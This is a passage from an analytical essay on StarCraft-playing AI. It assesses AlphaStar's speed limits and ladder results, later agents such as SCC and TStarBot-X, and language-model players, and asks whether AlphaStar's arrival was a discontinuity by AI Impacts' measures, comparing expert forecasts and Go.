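A fair speed limit has to account for more than actions per minute. Korzekwa's analysis suggests that it would have to separate useful orders in battle from repeated keystrokes and routine work in the base. It would also have to allow for accuracy, since a program never misses a click, and for the time a person spends moving the screen. A cautious limit would be a speed at which people are known to win. In his sample, the lowest peak speed in combat by a winning professional was 215 actions per minute.

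For the ladder test, DeepMind dealt with part of this by counting camera movements toward a limit of 22 orders in five seconds, so AlphaStar had to give up other actions to look around. But the limit is hard to compare with a human player's speed, because the game can count one of these orders as up to three actions, according to a footnote in DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019).

The speeds on the ladder are more informative. AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute depending on its race, while its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317. Its peak speeds were also lower than theirs. The human figures again include repeated keys, but Korzekwa saw a clear change in the suspected AlphaStar games, where the highest peak he noticed was 380 actions per minute, outside combat.

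AlphaStar still received exact information about units instead of having to read a picture, and it could select units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can, but it was less precise than a person when aiming at a point on the screen. TLO judged the conditions fair and said the new version didn't feel superhuman. He had lost to the earlier version, so he could compare the two, but he was also part of the AlphaStar team and an author of the paper.

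The ladder result is therefore better evidence of good decisions than the wins over MaNa and TLO, even though most ladder opponents were weaker. A longer series between one fixed agent and a top professional, under the ladder limits, would have tested both speed and exploitability, but DeepMind didn't report one.

### Later agents against people

Other teams soon reached similar levels with much less computing power. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a Terran agent on about 105,000 human games. Each agent in its league played the equivalent of 30 years, compared with up to 200 for AlphaStar. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a Zerg agent at Tencent with 144 graphics processors.

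| Agent | Opponents | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| SCC | Players from Diamond to Grandmaster, five games each | Won every game |
| SCC | Two top professionals | Won 4–0 in total |
| TStarBot-X | Two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster | Won 24–0 in total |
| TStarBot-X | Two Grandmaster players | Won 11–1 in total |

SCC's wins over professionals support the first AlphaStar version's result from December 2018, but they have the same weakness because Wang and colleagues used similar conditions. Four games is also a small sample. If SCC and the professionals had been equally strong, SCC would have won all four about once in 16 attempts.

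TStarBot-X gives the best evidence on repeated play. People had often needed only a game or two to learn to beat a hand-written bot, but one Master player lost 11 games to TStarBot-X and the other lost 13. They may have lost partly because both played Zerg, which wasn't their usual race. The agent also varied its strategy from game to game. One of the Grandmaster players, a Zerg specialist, won one game out of five and noticed that the agent multitasked poorly. It played without a camera, but its average speed of 232 actions per minute was lower than many experts'.

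AlphaStar depended heavily on its scale. When Han and colleagues at Tencent first copied its league with far less computing power, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. They got past this by training some exploiters on particular strategies from human games and by adding a few hand-written rules, such as making a flying detector after seeing a lurker. The rules only guided training, and the network could still learn to do something better.

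Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, worked on another weakness of AlphaStar, its slow response to the opponent's actions. They trained exploiters to pursue particular goals and rewarded agents for scouting that helped predict the enemy's strategy. They describe the resulting agent as superhuman and stronger than AlphaStar, with far less computing power. However, being stronger than another agent isn't enough to show that it is superhuman.

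### Language models as players

More recent work uses large language models, which play using written descriptions of the game. In TextStarCraft II, an environment introduced in 2024, the model makes high-level decisions and other code handles micromanagement. According to *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), most of the models tested in this environment beat level 5 of the built-in AI's ten levels. The built-in AI is scripted, and it doesn't cheat until level 8. This result doesn't show how the models compare with human players.

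These models may respond too slowly, because the situation can change before they produce an answer. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on several video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model generates its answer. This makes it easier to compare the models' planning, but a normal game against a human wouldn't pause. *Adaptive Command* (2025) has a language model adjust another program's policy during play, and *JEV-Star* (2026) combines language-model planning with control designed to run fast and use little compute.

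*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the older idea of looking ahead. Its agent proposes an action, uses a second model to predict what it would see a short time later, and then revises the action. UAlbertaBot used its combat simulator in a similar way, but programmers had to write that simulator by hand, and it covered only battles. The newer model learns its predictions and covers the game as the player sees it, including the fog of war.

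Apparently no language model has beaten a skilled person at the full game in a published match. This doesn't mean current models couldn't do it. The models tested in 2024 and 2025 were much weaker than those available in late 2026, and researchers have mostly used the built-in AI as the opponent because it is always available and plays at a fixed level.

Language models may also be more useful as programmers than as players. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studies coding agents as game-AI researchers in games including StarCraft II. A bot that such an agent writes could play at full speed without waiting for a language model.

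## Was the change a discontinuity?

AlphaStar probably reached professional level roughly 5 to 20 years before hand-written bots would have at their earlier rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress. It is unclear whether AlphaStar qualifies, mainly because nobody knows how fast the older bots were improving against people.

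### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new result with the trend before it:

size of jump = (new progress / earlier progress per year) − years since the last result

Its example is a measure that stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the progress expected over that time at once has no discontinuity.

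AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A researcher also judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend. A result that departs from the trend isn't very surprising if the earlier results are few or erratic. The group generally doesn't measure a jump if there are fewer than two earlier results or if it thinks it is missing some, and both are problems for StarCraft.

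### The 21-year timeline

AI Impacts didn't include StarCraft among the case studies in that investigation, but it published a timeline. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner level in 1998 to a high professional level in 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa.

The timeline has no results between those two dates, and the first date is uncertain. Korzekwa's impression is that programmers could have written a bot that beat beginners without cheating as soon as Brood War came out. He bases this on private conversations with people who write tournament bots and says it is uncertain. He doesn't name a bot from 1998 or give a score.

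The end date is firmer than the start date, but the label "superhuman" overstates AlphaStar's level. The timeline's table calls the whole period "beginner to superhuman", while the text describes AlphaStar only as broadly at a high professional level and says the match doesn't show it was better than MaNa in general. The two dates also come from different games, the start date from Brood War and the end date from StarCraft II.

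The total time bots took to get from beginner to professional level doesn't show whether they improved suddenly at the end. Suppose, as an invented example, that bots covered half the distance in the first 20 years, or 2.5% a year, and the other half in the last year. The second half would have taken another 20 years at the old rate, so the jump put bots 19 years ahead of that rate. Steady progress over the same 21 years would include no jump.

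The average is also misleading because few people were writing bots for about the first half of the 21 years. Most bot programmers started only after BWAPI appeared in 2009.

### Putting bots and people on one scale

The Sejong study is the best starting point because its 18 bots all played the same three groups of people. The bots were about 780 Elo points behind the experts. Most of those experts weren't professionals, so the table's rough scale is based on the assumption that a professional is 200 points stronger than the study's average expert and would win about 76% of games between them.

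| Group | Elo points relative to a professional |
|---|---|
| Professionals | 0 |
| Sejong experts | −200 |
| Sejong medium players | −550 |
| Sejong novices | −810 |
| Bots from 2011 to 2015 | −980 |

Other results are hard to put on the same scale. EISBot was about 92 points behind its opponents on ICCup in 2010. If those opponents were as good as Sejong's novices, EISBot would be at about −900, ahead of later bots that were almost certainly better. The ICCup players were therefore probably weaker than the novices, but nobody measured by how much. The exhibition matches show only that the bots were probably at least 260 points behind, and the 2016 league had too few games for an estimate.

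The rate of progress is even less certain. In the Sejong study, the 2015 bots did about 100 points better against people than the bots from 2011 to 2014. They were two and a half years newer on average, which implies a gain of about 40 points a year, although the difference could be luck. Contests between bots suggest gains of 40 to 120 points a year. The calculation below uses 40 as the slow trend and 120 as the fast one.

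1. Hand-written bots start 980 points below professionals in 2015.
2. On the slow trend, they need 980 / 40 = 24.5 years and reach professional level in about 2040.
3. On the fast trend, they need 980 / 120 = 8.2 years and get there in about 2023.
4. AlphaStar got there at the end of 2018, about three years after the 2015 bots. The jump is therefore about 21 years on the slow trend and 5 on the fast one.

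Whether the change was a discontinuity also depends on the starting gap. The Sejong results are compatible with bots being 480 to 1,420 points below the experts, or 680 to 1,620 points below professionals.

| Gap to professionals in 2015 | Level reached, slow trend | Jump | Level reached, fast trend | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 points | 2032 | 14 years | 2021 | 3 years |
| 980 points | 2040 | 21 years | 2023 | 5 years |
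| 1,620 points | 2056 | 37 years | 2029 | 10 years |

Using the middle estimate of the gap, the jump equals more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate if bots had been gaining less than about 75 points a year against people, and more than 100 years only if they had been gaining less than about ten. The win rates in the Sejong researchers' study suggest that bots were gaining more than ten points a year, although the researchers' conclusion that bots had made "little progress" could, taken literally, support such a low rate.

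Two choices in this calculation affect the size of the jump in opposite directions. AI Impacts normally records the best performance at each date, but the 980 points describe an average of 18 leading bots. If the best bot was 200 points ahead of that average, the jump shrinks by five years on the slow trend and by less than two on the fast one. The calculation also puts AlphaStar exactly at professional level, which fits its later ladder rating but not its ten straight wins in December 2018. Those wins suggest a lead of at least 180 points over its opponents under the conditions of those matches, which would add 1.5 to 4.5 years to the jump.

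On the fast trend with the middle gap, hand-written bots would have matched professionals in about 2023. No published match shows that they did, and the AIIDE contest's website still described the best humans as stronger in 2024. This is evidence that the bots improved by less than 120 points a year, but it isn't conclusive, because few strong players have published games against the newest bots, and AlphaStar may have drawn some talented programmers away from the older methods.

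By AI Impacts' standards, the jump could be a moderate discontinuity but not a robust one. The trend before it consists of two groups of bots from one study, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The jump looks different when measured by percentile. EISBot ranked above 48% of ICCup accounts in 2010, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019. EISBot's result is the only earlier one, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare the jump with. It also comes from a different ladder, where many accounts were barely used.

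Even with better data, percentiles would understate much of the change at the top. Suppose bots had risen three points a year for ten years, from the 60th percentile to the 90th. A jump from there to the 99.8th percentile would equal only about three years of progress at that rate, although the gain in skill might be larger than that of the previous ten years.

A count of wins over professionals makes any route to professional level look sudden, even a gradual one. The count stays at zero while bots improve from beginner to strong amateur, then rises once one of them is good enough to beat a professional.

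*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar effect in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liner, so the record reflected years of gradual improvement all at once. StarCraft programs had to be good at economy, scouting and combat before they could win even one serious game against a professional, so gradual improvement in each could have gone unnoticed.

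In principle, Elo avoids both problems. But it treats strength as a single quantity, which often didn't fit StarCraft bots, and it requires many games between opponents who each win some of the time. Hardly anyone arranged such games between bots and people.

### What else changed besides the method

The calculation treats Brood War and StarCraft II as one game. We can compare bots within StarCraft II in 2018, when Tencent's hand-written TStarBot2 won two of nine games against competitive amateurs. Sun and colleagues report that it consistently beat every level of the built-in AI, so it was a competent program. Three months later, AlphaStar was beating professionals.

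This shows a large difference between two programs in the same game, but it doesn't measure the jump in years. TStarBot2 provides only one earlier result. It may not have been the best hand-written bot in StarCraft II, and it played people only in Zerg-against-Zerg games on one map. StarCraft II bots also had a shorter history, so a weak one in 2018 doesn't show that the older approach had reached its limit.

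DeepMind also had far better tools and data. It worked with Blizzard and trained AlphaStar on nearly a million recorded games, whereas Brood War programmers relied on an unofficial library and couldn't see the game's code.

Differences in limits on command speed probably make the jump look smaller than it was. The hand-written bots could issue commands at any rate, while AlphaStar had at least a loose limit in December 2018 and a tighter one on the ladder. *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* points out that unfair advantages were less of a concern with earlier StarCraft programs because those programs were much less able to beat people.

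The biggest problem is the shortage of games between 2015 and 2018. Bots such as SAIDA and Locutus never played a group like Sejong's experts, so some of AlphaStar's apparent jump may be progress that hand-written bots had already made. On the two trends, they would have gained between 120 and 360 of the 980 points by the end of 2018. The formula accounts for this by subtracting the three years, but only if the bots stayed on trend. If they improved faster after 2015, as the growing number of updates on the bot ladder suggests they might have, AlphaStar's lead was smaller than calculated.

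### What people expected at the time

A jump relative to an old trend may not surprise forecasters, because they can take account of new methods, funding and teams. Comparing the change with forecasts is therefore a separate test from comparing it with the trend.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Oriol Vinyals | Bots among the top 5% of players within two to three years | No bot had shown this by 2013 |
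| 2013 | David Churchill | Best professionals ahead for at least five to ten more years | AlphaStar beat two professionals after about five |
| 2016 | Surveyed AI researchers | Even chance of beating the best StarCraft II players by 2021 or 2022, from video of the screen | AlphaStar beat professionals in 2018, but without using video |
| 2017 | Song Byung-gu | People may start to lose within three to four years if large companies put in more effort | AlphaStar beat professionals after 14 months |

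Vinyals made his prediction after beating krasi0. Campbell quotes him as also saying that a win over the best human player didn't seem "out of the question". He was much too optimistic about the bots of that period. Skynet lost easily to Bakuryu in 2012, and the bots in the Sejong study won only 8% of their games against medium players. About six years after his deadline, AlphaStar, which Vinyals helped to build, became the first StarCraft program with a measured rank in the top 5%.

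AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked about a harder task than beating a professional. The program had to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time "given a video of the screen". The survey counted the task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in under a year, even if none chose to.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked only 24 researchers when AI would beat the best human StarCraft II players. Those who estimated dates gave medians of two years for a 10% chance, five for a 50% chance and ten for a 90% chance. Those who estimated the probability by a fixed date gave a median of only 70% within ten years, so the wording of the question changed the answer considerably. The two groups combined gave a 50% chance after six years.

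AlphaStar beat MaNa two and a half years after the survey, slightly after the date by which the typical respondent saw a 10% chance of success. If the survey had asked about a win like this one, AlphaStar would have been early, though within the range that researchers considered possible. But the survey asked about beating the best players in the world using video, while AlphaStar received lists of units and didn't face the best players.

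Most people who later checked the forecast therefore did not count it as fulfilled. In *atari early*, Grace thought AI was close on StarCraft but hadn't met the exact wording. A March 2023 update to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* also marked the task as not met. Its author, who worked at Rethink Priorities, looked only for public demonstrations, a stricter test than whether a laboratory could have done it within a year.

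The 2023 survey included the same question, but this isn't further evidence that the task remained unsolved. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept all the 2016 tasks, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them.

Even Vinyals was cautious shortly before AlphaStar's success. Korzekwa records that in March 2018 Vinyals didn't know whether DeepMind's program could beat the best players. When asked on 3 November whether people could play against it that day, Vinyals replied that it was "still a bit early in the research". It beat TLO 5–0 less than six weeks later. He may have been keeping its progress secret, but his remark is also consistent with the program improving very quickly.

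After DeepMind announced the results, Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and members of an online group when they had expected such a win. On average, they said it had come less than a year earlier than they had expected. This is weak evidence, because people tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened than they were, and Korzekwa thought he had worded the questions too loosely to infer much from the answers. He also suspected that some respondents had moved their forecasts earlier in 2016, when they learned that DeepMind was working on the game.

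The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected success much sooner than the slow trend for hand-written bots suggested. They probably had deep learning in mind, and AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players two months earlier.

Grace found that such predictions are sometimes possible even for very large jumps. The first intercontinental missile greatly increased how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, but anyone who had compared the progress of rockets with that of aircraft could have predicted the jump. Deep learning also made visible progress in StarCraft II before it beat professionals. DeepMind's published networks couldn't beat the easiest built-in AI in August 2017, Tencent's agent beat the hardest one in September 2018, and AlphaStar beat professionals that December. This new trend was much steeper than the old one, but it was so short that few people could have relied on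 it.

### Was it the method or the money?

Kim Kyung-joong, who led the team behind MJ bot, thought the method mattered most. The Korea Times (2021) quotes him as saying after Song's matches that he had expected the bot to lose because it followed scripts, unlike the self-learning Go program AlphaGo. On this view, hand-written bots weren't usefully closing the gap, because their programmers had to foresee each situation and a professional could always create one they hadn't foreseen.

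The history of the bots supports much of this. Fixing known mistakes helped them against each other, yet experts still found new ones within a game or two. AlphaStar's league, by contrast, searched for weaknesses automatically. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that the old bots weren't improving at all against people, and slow improvement might eventually have been enough.

AlphaStar may instead have been a predictable result of money and effort. Most hand-written bots came from students, hobbyists and small academic groups. DeepMind had a large professional team and hundreds of specialised chips. If hand-written bots had received the same resources, they might have improved much faster.

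A smaller deep-learning project shows that the method alone wasn't enough. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) describes LastOrder, a Brood War bot that used deep reinforcement learning for its larger decisions. After training against the 28 bots from the 2017 AIIDE contest, it won 83% of 8,000 games against them. It then finished only 11th of 25 in the 2018 contest. Its developers attributed this to opponents' better unit control and a lack of Terran bots in its training.

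LastOrder learned only part of the game, so it doesn't show what a complete learned bot could have done with a small budget. But it does show that adding deep reinforcement learning was not enough to clearly outperform the hand-written bots.

Corporate funding without deep learning didn't produce a jump either. There is no sign that Samsung's SAIDA or Facebook's hand-written version of CherryPi reached expert level. Both companies probably spent less than DeepMind, so these cases are only a partial test. SCC and TStarBot-X later succeeded with far less computing power, which suggests that much of the spending on AlphaStar went into discovering what worked.

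The best explanation is therefore that the method and the money were both necessary. AlphaStar's method needed a large amount of practice to work, and nobody had found a way for hand-written bots to use that much practice to play better.

AI Impacts measures how far a result departs from the trend, whatever caused it, so a jump that took a large investment can still be a discontinuity. Grace found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight, and their development cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The cause matters more for deciding whether to expect similar jumps elsewhere. If money was decisive in StarCraft, such jumps are more likely in games and tasks that large laboratories haven't yet tried seriously.

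### Was a win at a game of quick hands surprising?

Some players saw little reason for surprise, because StarCraft heavily rewards dexterity. In their view, people have little time to think during a game and mostly carry out openings and responses they have practised. A computer never misclicks and can follow several battles at once, so it only needed to be reasonably good at everything else.

Some commenters had made a similar prediction about Overmind in an online discussion of the bot. One was fairly sure that its control of mutalisks could beat any human player, and another was surprised that people could put up any resistance at all. A third said that a player could gain such an advantage through strategy that the bot's control no longer mattered, which turned out to be the better answer.

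If dexterity mattered that much, the older bots should have started winning years earlier. They had practised openings and even more speed than AlphaStar.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. A fast, accurate program may be able to beat a professional without being as good at strategy, so a modest improvement in its decisions could turn consistent losses into wins. The change in results would then look more sudden than the change in understanding behind it. This argument applies especially to AlphaStar's wins in December 2018, before DeepMind tightened its speed limit.

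### The comparison with Go

AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go, had a smaller gap to close with top human players. Search programs were already strong amateurs before it appeared, while the best StarCraft bots still had trouble with ordinary competitive players in 2016. According to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the first Go program appeared in 1968, programs were above beginner level by 1987, and they reached the top in 2017. That is more than 30 years from beginner to the highest level, compared with about 21 in the StarCraft timeline. But the comparison has little value, because both totals depend on uncertain early dates and the StarCraft total includes a decade with few attempts.

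Go also had more visible steps near the end. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* reports that AlphaGo won all five of its formal games against the European champion Fan Hui but lost two of five informal games with less time per move. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 363 points in five months, three times what the fast trend for StarCraft bots would give in a year.

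The Elo gain comes from games between two versions of one program, so it may overstate the improvement against people. It still suggests that deep learning changed the rate of progress as well as the level. Grace noticed the same pattern in other technologies. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts investigated, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a discontinuity.

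According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts considered Go a particularly important case to check and wanted the ratings adjusted for hardware. This adjustment would separate the effect of better programs from that of faster computers. It would be nearly impossible for StarCraft, because the older bots used little computing power and couldn't have made use of more.

The two AI trends the group did examine were smoother. Chess ratings never jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, but the programs relied on search for nearly all of that time, so chess isn't a good test of what a new method can do. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular for image recognition, is a closer parallel. It was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two earlier years of contest results, which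 is hardly better evidence than there is for StarCraft.
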